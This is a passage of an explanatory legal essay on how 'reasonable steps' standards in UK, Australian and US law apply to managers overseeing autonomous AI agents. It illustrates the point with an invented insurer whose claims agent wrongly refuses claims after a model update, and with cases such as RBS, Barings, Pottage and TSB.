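# The reasonable steps test and adequate oversight of autonomous AI agents

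## What is a reasonable steps test, and why is it being applied to AI agents?

A reasonable steps test is a legal standard for judging a person in charge of something. When a breach or harm occurs in their area, a court or regulator asks whether they did what could reasonably be expected of someone in their position to prevent it. Several bodies of law contain a version of the test. In UK finance, it helps decide whether a named manager is personally liable for a failure further down the firm. Its drafters had human staff in mind, but firms have begun to give some of their staff's work to AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as making payments, sending messages or changing code, without a person directing each one.

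An insurer might use an AI agent to handle claims for water damage in the home. The agent reads each claim, checks it against the policy, writes to the customer if a document is missing, and then pays or refuses. For four months the figures look good. Then complaints pile up, and the insurer finds that the agent has refused about three hundred valid claims since the supplier updated the model, and has paid a few dozen that any experienced handler would have queried. The insurer has to correct those claims. The regulator also writes to the manager in charge of claims, asking what the manager found out about the agent before it went live, how much it could pay without further review, who was reading the refusals, and why nobody caught the errors for four months.

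The insurer is invented, but real firms already run similar systems. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes seven AI agents that work through food-spoilage claims in Australia, with a human making the final decision on each payout. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025 and sent the uncertain ones to people. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that NatWest has tested agents that investigate and analyse customer complaints.

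### Who answers for an agent

Sheldon Mills (2026) complains in *AI and the future of retail financial services* that firms use the word "agent" for older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. Mills led this review, usually called the Mills Review, for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. He says a genuine agent decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a human for input. By that standard, the German pet insurance system looks closer to ordinary automation, because software reads an invoice, models check the fields, and the system compares them with the policy.

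The deployer is the firm or person that puts an agent to work, and the developer is the company that built the agent's model. In the water-damage case, the insurer is the deployer. It may have bought the agent from a software supplier that rents the model from the developer, so the claims manager may never have spoken to the developer. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's position in November that accountability stays with the regulated business and its senior management, whether the firm builds its own AI or relies on an outside company's.

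The firm's liability is separate from the manager's. The insurer owes its customers their money because it promised them cover, whatever caused the refusals. If it also broke regulatory rules, the FCA can fine it. The manager's personal liability depends on what the manager did, and a firm can break the rules even when the manager took every reasonable precaution.

Mills gives a reason to pursue individuals even when the firm pays, and it has some force for AI in particular. A firm racing to adopt the technology might go for growth at all costs and treat regulatory fines as one more expense. A manager would find it harder to see a personal penalty that way. Mills also notes the Law Commission's position that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute the agent itself.

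### Judging conduct, not results

The Royal Bank of Scotland failed in October 2008, and the government put £45.5 billion into it to prevent a collapse. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, investigated and concluded that it had no case with a reasonable chance of success. The chairman's foreword to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) explains why. UK law had no "strict liability" for bank failure, meaning liability based on the bad result alone. The regulator needed clear evidence that particular people had been incompetent or dishonest, or had lacked integrity. It could punish a commercial misjudgement only if the processes behind it were clearly deficient or the judgement itself was clearly outside what one might consider reasonable. It had to assess reasonableness on the information available at the time.

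RBS went ahead with its takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO based on information that amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". The foreword calls the checks clearly inadequate for the risks. But the FSA's enforcement lawyers thought a case over them had minimal chances of success, because no code or standard defined adequate checks and other contested takeovers had gone ahead on similarly limited research.

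The FSA applied older rules than those a manager would face today, but its reasoning bears on the water-damage claims in two ways. First, a fair judge would assess the manager on what they knew, or could have found out, while the agent was running, and not on what was learned afterwards. Second, until regulators or the industry settle what adequate testing of an agent involves, a manager who did very little can reply that other firms did no more. Both points are inferred from a banking case, and few decided cases apply any version of the test to AI agents.

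### How the banking crisis produced named managers

Almost nobody, including the regulator, was satisfied with the outcome at RBS. The FSA's chairman thought there was a strong argument for new rules and set out some options. One was strict liability for executives and directors. Another was to automatically ban the leaders of a failed bank unless they could show that they had tried to identify and fix the causes of its failure. A third was to hold back more of their pay and cancel it if the bank failed. He warned in the foreword that strict liability could be unjust in particular cases and might deter capable people from working in banks.

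Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards, which reported in June 2013. According to UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*, senior figures had continued to shelter "behind an accountability firewall". The FCA (2013), which had by then taken over conduct regulation from the FSA, said that they did this by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions when things went wrong.

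The Commission proposed tying the important responsibilities in a bank to individual people in advance. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Changing Banking for Good or for Better?* (2013) describes how, under this proposal, senior bankers would remain responsible for their designated functions even after delegating them to other staff. In *Our response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, the FCA promised a consultation in 2014 on a new regime for deposit-takers. The resulting Senior Managers Regime (in full, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime) took effect for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other regulated financial firms.

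Under the regime, a firm allocates its key areas to senior managers and applies to the FCA for approval of each manager. A Statement of Responsibilities records what each manager answers for. Every manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in their area. The regime therefore does not impose strict liability, but it makes ignorance a much weaker excuse, because a manager who did not know about a breach must expect to explain why. The statutory wording determines what a regulator has to show and who carries the burden of proof (which side loses if the evidence does not settle a point).

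That history matters for AI agents because "the model is a black box and I could not have known" sounds much like the excuse the regime's designers set out to remove. It may be a better excuse now, since a banker in 2007 could at least have asked the traders what they were doing.

Even identifying the named person takes some work. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, points out that many people may be involved in approving, deploying and monitoring an AI tool. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, have told a parliamentary committee that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention in many firms to fall on the chief operations function, which normally looks after technology. At the invented insurer, the heads of claims and operations could each say the other was responsible for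 the agent, since it involves both claims and technology. A Statement of Responsibilities should prevent this if whoever drafted it considered agents.

The FCA has deliberately chosen to apply this test to AI. FOW (2026), a derivatives trade publication, reported in June that the FCA would not introduce new regulations for AI and would rely on existing frameworks, including the Senior Managers Regime. The industry seems content with that. Mills writes that no firm that contributed to the Mills Review argued for changing the accountability model, although many were still working out how to comply with it as they automated more.

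### Five levels of autonomy

How hard the test is to apply depends on how much the agent does alone. Mills uses a five-level scale of autonomy, for which the Review cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. Each level is named after the human's role, so a "consultant" is a person whom the AI consults. The table gives one of Mills's consumer examples for each level, with the Review's rating of how well the Senior Managers Regime works at that level.

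| Level | Role of the human | Example | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: uses AI as a tool | AI summarises the terms of a product | Operates effectively |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and acts together with AI | AI compares savings products while the user refines the search | Operates effectively |
| 3 | Consultant: gives guidance and decides | AI builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences | Operates effectively, but people may need to challenge the AI's output |
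| 4 | Approver: signs off key steps | AI prepares a transfer for approval | Increasing complexity |
| 5 | Observer: monitors results | AI carries out actions within agreed limits and logs them for review | Pressure point |

Allianz's Australian claims system is at level 4 because a person decides each payout. The water-damage agent is at level 5 because it pays or refuses claims by itself, and people can review its decisions only afterwards.

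The Review is concerned that overseeing the process becomes harder at level 4, even though it remains clear who is accountable. At level 5, it expects managers to have trouble producing evidence of "meaningful human control". Mills attributes this to the opacity of more autonomous systems and to model drift, in which a model's performance changes as the world around it changes. The Review warns that, without guidance, the regulator could be unable to identify who was actually responsible for a decision, or the responsible person could have had no real means of controlling it.

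Other rules come under strain at different points on the scale. Rules on operational resilience, which require a firm to keep important services running, come under strain at level 1 because so many firms depend on the same few AI suppliers. The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, come under strain starting at level 4.

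These non-binding ratings are one reviewer's judgement, informed by 140 written submissions and many meetings. They may also be too pessimistic. Mills accepts that future models may be less opaque than current ones, and that better tools for checking a system before and after launch could help managers take reasonable steps. Most deployments are still limited in scope and have people overseeing them. But more than half of the firms in a 2026 industry survey that Mills cites were piloting or deploying agents, and agents can work alone for increasingly long periods. The research group METR, also cited in the Review, estimated that the length of software task a leading model could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That success rate would be poor for a system that pays claims, and an agent that works for 12 hours between check-ins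 leaves its manager at level 5, more or less by default.

### A test for people who supervise people

The Commission of 2013 wanted senior bankers to answer for work they had passed to "another staff member", which assumed that a person would be doing the work. Mills likewise observes that the framework as a whole was designed for "primarily human-mediated interactions". The manager of a human claims handler can check references, sit in on calls and ask why a particular claim failed. The handler gets through perhaps twenty files a day, so a bad habit does limited damage before somebody spots it. The handler also remains the same person from one week to the next.

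Mills (2026) had raised the problem a little over five months before the Review came out, in *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, a speech on 28 January 2026 to firms testing new AI products with the FCA. Mills told them that financial rules came from a world in which firms updated their systems occasionally, models behaved predictably and responsibility clearly lay within the firm. AI puts all three assumptions in doubt. Harm can now spread in hours rather than months, and responsibility is shared among developers, data providers, the companies that host models and the regulated firms themselves. Mills asked what reasonable steps look like when "the model you rely on updates weekly", contains components the firm does not directly control, or behaves differently as soon as new data arrives.

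Mills left the question open, and it is a practical one. Suppose that in January the claims manager ran the agent on two thousand old claims, had experienced handlers mark its decisions, fixed the problems they found and only then signed it off. By the end of February the supplier has changed the model eight times. The file still shows that the manager was careful, but its test results are for a version no longer in use. Repeating the whole exercise every week might cost more than the agent saves, but if the manager never repeats it, new versions will handle customers' claims before the manager has tested them.

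## What exactly must be shown, and who has to show it?

The law that applies determines how far the January test file would protect the claims manager. Under some laws, a regulator would have to prove that a reasonable manager would have tested the February versions too. Under others, the insurer would have to prove that it had done everything it reasonably could, and a gap in the file would count against it. Only the second is strictly a "reasonable steps defence", because a defence is something the defendant has to prove, but people use the term for both. The UK rules for senior managers do not contain such a defence.

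### The UK test for senior managers

The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) describes three grounds for disciplining a senior manager. The manager may have broken the conduct rules, been knowingly concerned in the firm's breach, or failed in the "duty of responsibility", and the FCA can combine these grounds. The duty of responsibility is the reasonable steps test in its statutory form. It comes from section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, in *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities*, and the FCA has to establish four things:

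1. The person was a senior manager of the firm.
2. The firm was in breach of a regulatory requirement at that time.
3. The manager was then responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred.
4. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position "could reasonably be expected to take" to avoid the breach occurring or continuing.

Section 66B gives the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) a matching power.

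The *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* originally put the burden of proving the fourth point on the manager. Once the regulator had established the first three, the manager was guilty unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken the reasonable steps. Venkata (2016) recalls in *A change of heart* that the Commission on Banking Standards had strongly recommended this "reverse burden of proof" and that the government and both regulators had supported it. The Treasury abandoned it in October 2015. Kingsley Napley (2015), a law firm, quoted a paper in which the Treasury promised that the reversed burden would not take effect when the regime began the following March, and observed that nobody had yet explained the change.

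The *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* deleted the clause that let managers escape liability and moved its wording, almost unchanged, into the list of things the regulator must establish. According to the note attached to *The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 (Commencement No. 1)* regulations, since 10 May 2016 a senior manager has been guilty on this ground only if the FCA or PRA "can prove" that the manager did not take reasonable steps. A regulator can lose on that point even when the firm was plainly at fault. CMS's *Investigations and enforcement* recounts how the FSA did so under older rules, in its case against a bank executive named Pottage.

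A senior manager can break the conduct rules even if the firm itself has broken nothing. The FCA's *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules* (2016) requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively, that it complies with regulatory requirements, and that they delegate only to an appropriate person and oversee that person effectively. The PRA has the same three rules. The FCA could therefore in principle act against a manager who supervised a claims agent badly, even if the agent had, by luck, made no serious mistakes. It would still have to show personal culpability, meaning conduct that was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard.

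For the statutory duty, *DEPP 6 Penalties*, in the FCA's handbook, compares the manager with a competent senior manager in the same position at that time, with the same role and responsibilities. The standard therefore depends partly on the manager's position. The head of claims at an insurer does not have to know how to build a language model, and a non-executive director might have to do less than an executive. But the standard makes no allowance for a manager who is less competent than the job requires.

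The chapter gives a non-exhaustive list of 18 considerations. They include the scale and complexity of the business, how long the manager had been in the role, whether they dealt with suspected problems promptly, and whether they put adequate systems and controls in place. The consideration most likely to trouble the claims manager is whether they understood the business well enough. A manager may fall short by not getting adequate reports or explanations in an area where they lack expertise, by not maintaining their understanding of something they delegated, or by not seeking independent expert opinion where it was needed. They may also fall short by expanding the business without assessing the risks, or by inadequately monitoring highly profitable business practices. That last example was presumably written with star traders in mind, but it also applies to an agent that wrongly refuses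 claims, because each wrong refusal looks like a saving until somebody complains.

### Lists of steps in Australian law

Australia's *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023*, which covers banks, insurers and pension funds, is the closest equivalent to the UK regime. An "accountable person" must take reasonable steps to prevent matters that would, or would be likely to, harm the firm's prudential standing or cause it to materially breach listed financial laws. Unlike section 66A, section 22 of the Australian Act gives examples of reasonable steps: appropriate governance, control and risk management; safeguards against inappropriate delegation; appropriate procedures for finding and fixing problems; and appropriate action in response to actual or suspected non-compliance.

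Each item depends on the word "appropriate" or its opposite, so a manager can learn from the list which subjects to cover but very little about how much to do on each. Ashurst's *Directors' and officers' duties through the lens of reasonable steps obligations* calls the standard "malleable" even with the list.

The Australian Act is firmer about shared responsibility. If two accountable persons have the same responsibility, each owes the full obligation. If the heads of claims and operations at the invented insurer were both responsible for the agent, neither could escape by blaming the other. The Act also requires the firm to have a policy of cutting an accountable person's variable pay in proportion to any failure, and the firm must normally hold back 40% of that pay for at least four years. A manager's own employer may therefore be the first to decide whether the manager took reasonable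 steps. The sections that set out the duty contain no special rule on the burden of proof, so it normally falls on whoever alleges a failure.

Australian work safety law goes further into detail. An officer of a business, such as a director, must exercise due diligence to ensure that the business meets its safety duties. Comcare's *Regulatory guide*, from the federal work safety regulator, sets out six things that section 27(5) of the Work Health and Safety Act 2011 requires officers to take reasonable steps to do:

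- keep their knowledge of health and safety up to date
- understand the operations of the business and the hazards they involve
- ensure that the business has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to reduce risks
- ensure that it has processes for receiving information about incidents and risks and responding in time
- ensure that it has, and carries out, processes for meeting its legal duties
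- verify that people are actually providing and using those resources and processes

The last item is the most useful one to apply to AI agents. A manager who commissions a dashboard of an agent's decisions has provided a resource, but verification also requires the manager to find out whether anyone opens it.

Comcare warns that completing all six steps does not guarantee compliance, since a particular business may require more. An officer can commit an offence without anyone being hurt, and the most serious category carries up to 15 years in prison. *Tooma's Annotated Work Health and Safety Act 2011* sets out that a court in New South Wales can convict an officer whether or not it has convicted the business. However, these are criminal charges, so the prosecution must prove them beyond reasonable doubt.

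The New South Wales Parliament has also written AI into this law. Its *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* extends a business's safety duty to risks from "digital work systems", a term that covers algorithms, artificial intelligence, automation and online platforms. Officers' due diligence would extend to these systems too. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* explains that most of the changes cannot start until at least a month after the state safety regulator issues guidelines. The law protects people's health and safety, so it would not help a policyholder whose claim for a wet ceiling was refused, but it could apply if the insurer's agent scheduled repair crews so tightly that they had no time to work safely.

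### Defences that the defendant must prove

Section 109 of the Equality Act 2010 makes a British employer liable for discrimination or harassment that an employee commits in the course of employment, even if the employer knew nothing about it. Under section 109(4), the employer is not liable if it shows that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the employee from doing that thing or anything like it. The word "all" makes this defence demanding, because an employer that took five sensible steps can still lose if it should reasonably have taken a sixth.

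*Allay (UK) Ltd v Gehlen* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2021) is the case most relevant to an old test file. A colleague had repeatedly made racist remarks to Mr Gehlen, who was of Indian origin. The employer relied on its equality and anti-harassment policies and on training it had given the colleague well over a year earlier. The employment tribunal found that the training was stale and that a reasonable employer would have refreshed it. One sign of this was that managers had learned of the remarks and failed to act. The appeal tribunal upheld the decision. It said a tribunal should consider what steps the employer took, whether they were reasonable, and whether any other reasonable step remained. The quality of the training also mattered, because brief and superficial training is unlikely to have much effect or to last.

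An employer's defence may fail even if the step it didn't take would not have worked. In *Canniffe v East Riding of Yorkshire Council* (2000), the appeal tribunal held that the likely success of a further step was worth considering but not decisive.

*Allay* concerned training for people, so applying it to software tests is an inference, but a reasonable one. After eight updates, the January tests are at least as out of date as the training was. A run of odd refusals would be a sign, to anyone who noticed it, that the tests had stopped working, just as the unreported remarks were a sign that the training had.

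Two UK criminal offences use a similar structure for whole organisations. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organisation is guilty if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent this. The offence of failure to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, applies to large organisations, which are those that meet two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2025). A large organisation commits the offence if an employee or other associated person commits a fraud intending to benefit it or its clients, unless it shows that it had reasonable prevention procedures or that it was reasonable in the circumstances to have none.

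The practical difference between "adequate" and "reasonable" may be small. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 concluded that "adequate" was no stricter than "reasonable in all the circumstances". "Adequate" still looks stricter, since a procedure that failed to stop a bribe was in one sense inadequate, and Browne Jacobson's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2023) suggests that the new wording, "reasonable", may make the defence easier to establish.

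These British defences are for employers and organisations, but a legislature can also give one to individuals. New Zealand's financial markets law gives directors a defence of "all reasonable steps". MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Directors due diligence defence* notes that the phrase was "all reasonable and proper steps" until 2019, when the legislature dropped "and proper", probably just to match another statute.

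### Good faith in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts ask much less of directors. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a settlement of claims that a health-care company's board had failed to stop illegal payments to doctors. It said directors would be liable for poor oversight only if they had failed to act in good faith, as shown by a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight. The state's Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). It said directors can be liable if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

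In Delaware, negligence is not enough to make directors liable for poor oversight. A board that read a quarterly report on its AI agents carelessly would probably not be liable, although the same carelessness could put a British senior manager in breach. Part of the reason is that Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith, so shareholders seeking damages from directors usually have to allege bad faith.

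The duty still has some force. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against the board of an ice cream maker after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The shareholders had alleged that the board had no committee, regular process or schedule for considering food safety, the company's most important risk. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in a case about McDonald's, that officers also owe oversight duties. By analogy, a company is more exposed to a *Caremark* claim if its main product is an AI agent and its board has no way of hearing about the agent's failures than if it uses an agent to book meeting rooms.

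### How courts and regulators measure reasonableness

Nobody has to guard against a harm that a reasonable person could not have foreseen, but a person can be liable even if the exact sequence of events was unforeseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held workmen's employers liable for a boy's burns from an unattended paraffin lamp, even though the burns were caused by an explosion that nobody could have expected. Similarly, a claims manager might not have foreseen that a model update would make an agent misread plumbers' reports. The manager probably needs only to have foreseen that an update might change the agent's decisions, which is common knowledge.

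A harm can be foreseeable but too unlikely to require precautions. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground injured a woman in the road. Batsmen had hit balls that far only about six times in some thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club was not negligent for continuing to play without a higher fence.

The American judge Learned Hand put the comparison of cost and risk into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Hand said that the owner's duty depended on three quantities, and that leaving out a precaution was negligent if

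B < P × L

B is the total burden of taking the precaution, including expense, delay and lost benefits. P is the probability that the harm will happen without the precaution, and L is the size of the loss if it does. P × L is therefore the expected loss, and a reasonable person takes the precaution when B is less than P × L. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, it is better to compare the extra burden of one more precaution with how much it reduces the expected loss.

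For an AI agent, B includes the wages of the people who review its work and the delay that review causes for customers with valid claims. L includes the customers' losses as well as the insurer's. P is harder to determine because nobody knows the agent's new error rate after an update. A manager can estimate it by checking a sample of decisions, though this is itself a precaution with a cost. If checking costs little and the possible loss is large, not knowing P is a poor excuse for doing nothing.

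Comparing marginal costs also helps with an example from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A senior manager approves an AI tool that tested well, after being advised that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same result sooner, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable but thinks the point arguable. The tool's average benefit is relevant only to the decision to use it. A regulator could accept that decision and still ask whether a further step, such as sending the riskier cases to a person, would have prevented much of the harm at little cost.

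The FCA reasons in a similar way to Hand's formula, although the formula is American negligence law and does not bind a British regulator. Under the FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules*, a business that chooses to enter high-risk areas needs stronger controls and monitoring. The guidance also lets a manager weigh the costs and benefits of an independent review's recommendations before deciding which to carry out. Australian safety law gives more weight to caution. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' guide, *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*, lists among the relevant factors whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. A precaution may therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the expected loss.

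Hand also wrote the leading American judgment on industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather reports that would have led them to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a good receiver was cheap and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He treated custom as evidence of what was reasonable, but left the final decision to the court.

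This weakens the argument that other firms did no more, which helped to protect the bankers at RBS. If most insurers run claims agents without sampling the refusals, sampling may be harder than it looks, or most insurers may be careless. English courts give custom more weight in matters of professional skill. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts is not negligent, although since *Bolitho* (1997) a court can reject a practice that has no logical basis. Insurers have hardly had time to form a settled professional practice for supervising AI agents.

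Official guidance offers firmer protection than custom does. The FCA undertakes not to act against anyone for behaviour it considers in line with its guidance, or with other material published to support its handbook, that was current at the time. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice. Whether the undertaking covers a manager who follows one of the good examples is untested, but it would be odd for the FCA to punish a manager for doing so.

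The FCA compares a manager with a competent manager "at that time", which also rules out hindsight. Under its guidance on delegation, a manager whose judgement turns out to be wrong is not in breach if they gave the matter due consideration and reached a reasonable conclusion. But ASFA's *Lessons from UK enforcement cases* (2025), written for Australian pension funds, reports concern among executives that the standard is subjective and that regulators apply it already knowing how events turned out.

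Experimental evidence supports the worry. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski gave people a case about whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who learned that a flood had happened judged the decision not to pay negligent.

The rule against hindsight protects someone who runs an agent for months less than someone who makes a single decision. Section 66A covers steps to stop a breach "continuing" as well as steps to prevent it, so what the manager should have known grows from week to week. For example, clean test results may justify launching an agent in January. If complaints have arrived by April and the manager does nothing, the FCA could judge that failure by what a competent manager would have learned from the complaints, without using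 hindsight.

### When the evidence about an agent is incomplete

The burden of proof matters most when nobody can establish what happened, and AI agents make that fairly likely. Suppose the insurer's supplier deletes its detailed logs after thirty days. By the time the complaints arrive, nobody can reconstruct which version of the agent refused which claim or why. Two handlers remember reading samples of the refusals in February, but they kept no notes.

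| Test | Who has to prove what | If the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| UK duty of responsibility | The regulator: that the senior manager did not take reasonable steps | The manager wins |
| Australia's Financial Accountability Regime | Normally whoever alleges it: that the accountable person did not take reasonable steps | The accountable person wins |
| Australian work safety duty | The prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt: that the officer did not exercise due diligence | The officer wins |
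| Equality Act, section 109(4) | The employer: that it took all reasonable steps | The employer loses |
| Failure to prevent bribery or fraud | The organisation: that it had adequate or reasonable procedures | The organisation loses |
| *Caremark* | The shareholders: that directors or officers acted in bad faith | The directors or officers win |

On this evidence, the FCA would struggle to prove that nobody had sampled the refusals, but it might not need to. It lists failing to ensure adequate reporting as an example of falling short, and four months without a written report on the agent is evidence of that failure, whatever the handlers remember. The missing logs would weaken the FCA's case more if it depended on a particular refusal that a competent manager would have noticed. In Delaware, shareholders would likewise have little need for the deleted logs if they could show that the board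 had never arranged to be told about the agent.

The insurer could be worse off than its manager. Suppose an employee trying to meet a savings target had set the agent to tell customers falsely that their policies excluded burst pipes. That could be a fraud intended to benefit the insurer. If the insurer was large enough for the offence to apply, it would have to prove that its prevention procedures were reasonable, and its best evidence might be the handlers' unrecorded sampling. But the manager could answer the FCA by pointing out that nobody could show the sampling had not happened.

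## How much may a responsible person leave to a delegate they cannot see into?

The claims manager cannot follow the reasoning of an agent that runs on a language model, and would not have time to read all its decisions even if each were perfectly explained. Managers have often been in a similar position with people. Here, a delegate is any person or thing that carries out a task for which the responsible person (the director, officer or senior manager whose steps are in question) still answers. A delegate is opaque if the responsible person cannot directly inspect or understand its reasoning or daily work. Examples include a trader in another country and a supplier that depends on 85 other companies. Courts and regulators have dealt with both, but their decisions concern people and companies. Whether a machine can be a delegate in law is a separate question, so anything those decisions imply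 about AI agents is an inference.

### Profits that did not fit the trade

Nick Leeson traded futures in Singapore for Barings, a London merchant bank. He also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, which let him hide his losses in an account numbered 88888. His managers in London believed that he was buying futures on one Asian exchange and selling the same futures on another at a slightly higher price. Such a trade carries little risk and should earn modest profits, but Leeson reported enormous profits and kept asking London for more cash. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended taking the record-keeping away from him, but he was still in charge of it in February 1995, when his losses of £827 million destroyed the bank.

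In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the High Court banned three Barings directors from running companies for between four and six years. The longest ban went to Ron Baker, who headed the part of the bank that included Leeson's trading. Baker had not known about the hidden account, but the court found that he did not properly understand the business he was responsible for and had failed to ask how an almost risk-free trade could make so much money. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal.

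The judge, Jonathan Parker, said that directors may delegate tasks and may trust the competence and integrity of the people below them to a reasonable extent. They must still supervise how those people do the work, and maintain enough knowledge of the business to do so. He declined to set a universal rule on how much supervision is enough, since that depends on the facts and the director's role.

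A claims agent could easily produce results that are suspiciously good, as Leeson's profits were. If the cost of claims fell by a fifth during a wet winter, with the same policies and customers, a competent claims manager would want to know why. The manager would not need to understand language models to ask, just as Baker did not need to see account 88888 to notice that the profits were too high for that kind of trading.

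### Colleagues who raised no alarm

John Pottage became chief executive of two UBS companies in the UK in September 2006. Over the next ten months several problems emerged, which JD Supra lists as alleged payment fraud, breaches of the rules on client money, unpaid tax obligations and unauthorised trading. Pottage had each problem investigated as it arose. An independent audit firm confirmed that the faults in the controls had been corrected, according to Comsure's *Senior management responsibility*. In July 2007 Pottage ordered a comprehensive review of the companies' risks and controls.

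The FSA thought this was too late and fined him £100,000. It argued that he should have started the review when he took the job, or at least when the problems began to look like signs of wider failings. It also said he should have checked the assurances he received that the controls had no fundamental faults.

The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulator's decisions, cleared Pottage in April 2012. It agreed that the companies had serious flaws in 2007, including poor management information and gaps in compliance monitoring. But according to the Law Gazette's digest *Financial services*, it found that too little evidence was apparent to him at the time to show that he needed to "dig deeper" in challenging his team. It also found that the steps he took were reasonable and that waiting until July 2007 for the wider review was within the bounds of reasonableness.

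He had good reasons for trusting what he heard. He took an active part in meetings with risk and compliance staff, and none of them suggested a wider review. Neither had the FSA, although the tribunal avoided ruling that he could rely on the FSA's silence. He also lacked the authority to change the risk framework. RPC's *Not so credible deterrence*, published in the week of the decision, notes that the tribunal repeatedly took into account that he was not a risk expert. A chief executive may rely on specialists after taking reasonable steps to probe and verify what they report.

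Senior managers were still open to regulatory action after the ruling. The Law Gazette stressed that the FSA had lost on the evidence and that the tribunal did not object in principle to holding managers accountable. A manager who had taken no part in the meetings, or had let the problems go uninvestigated, would have had a much weaker case.

Two of Pottage's advantages would be hard to reproduce with an AI agent. His specialists' job was to notice problems, so when they reported none, that was some evidence that there were none. If nobody at the insurer has the job of examining the agent's decisions, the absence of complaints from staff is very weak evidence. He could also treat the early problems as separate, since they arose in different activities. The claims agent runs one model across thousands of files, and whatever led it to misread one plumber's report has probably led it to misread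 others. One strange refusal is therefore a stronger reason to check the other files than a mistake by one of fifty human handlers would be.

### A supplier's letter of comfort

Carlos Abarca's case is the closest precedent for a bought-in technical system. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers that still ran on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, the two banks planned to move TSB to a new UK version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's IT company, SABIS, would build, test and operate. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), SABIS relied on 85 other companies, none of them under contract to TSB. Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS and had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm.

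TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The customer data transferred successfully, but the website, app, telephone banking and branches had serious failures. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve.

Two weeks before the move, TSB had asked SABIS for "comfort" that the platform would perform as agreed. SABIS replied in a letter to Abarca on 5 April. SABIS described the testing so far and said that a few tests remained for the next week or so, but that it felt comfortable they would reveal no cause for concern. It also said that three of its four most critical subcontractors had confirmed in writing that they were ready. SABIS had asked for those confirmations only the day before and did not pass them on to TSB at the time. The fourth arrived on 10 April. Counting SABIS's letter, all but one of the assurances listed tasks or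 tests still to do.

SABIS finished its remaining tests on 17 April. The same day, Abarca signed a statement for TSB's board that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation could be relied on. He gave no further explanation. The recommendation to go ahead was 972 pages long, but the directors' papers did not include the SABIS letter.

The PRA blamed Abarca for treating a forecast as a report of finished work, not for failing to test the platform himself. Even though the subcontractors had suitable contracts, he should have found out which preparations were complete and whether SABIS had questioned the subcontractors' confirmations or merely collected them. He could also have asked for an updated confirmation after the outstanding tests were over, before he signed anything.

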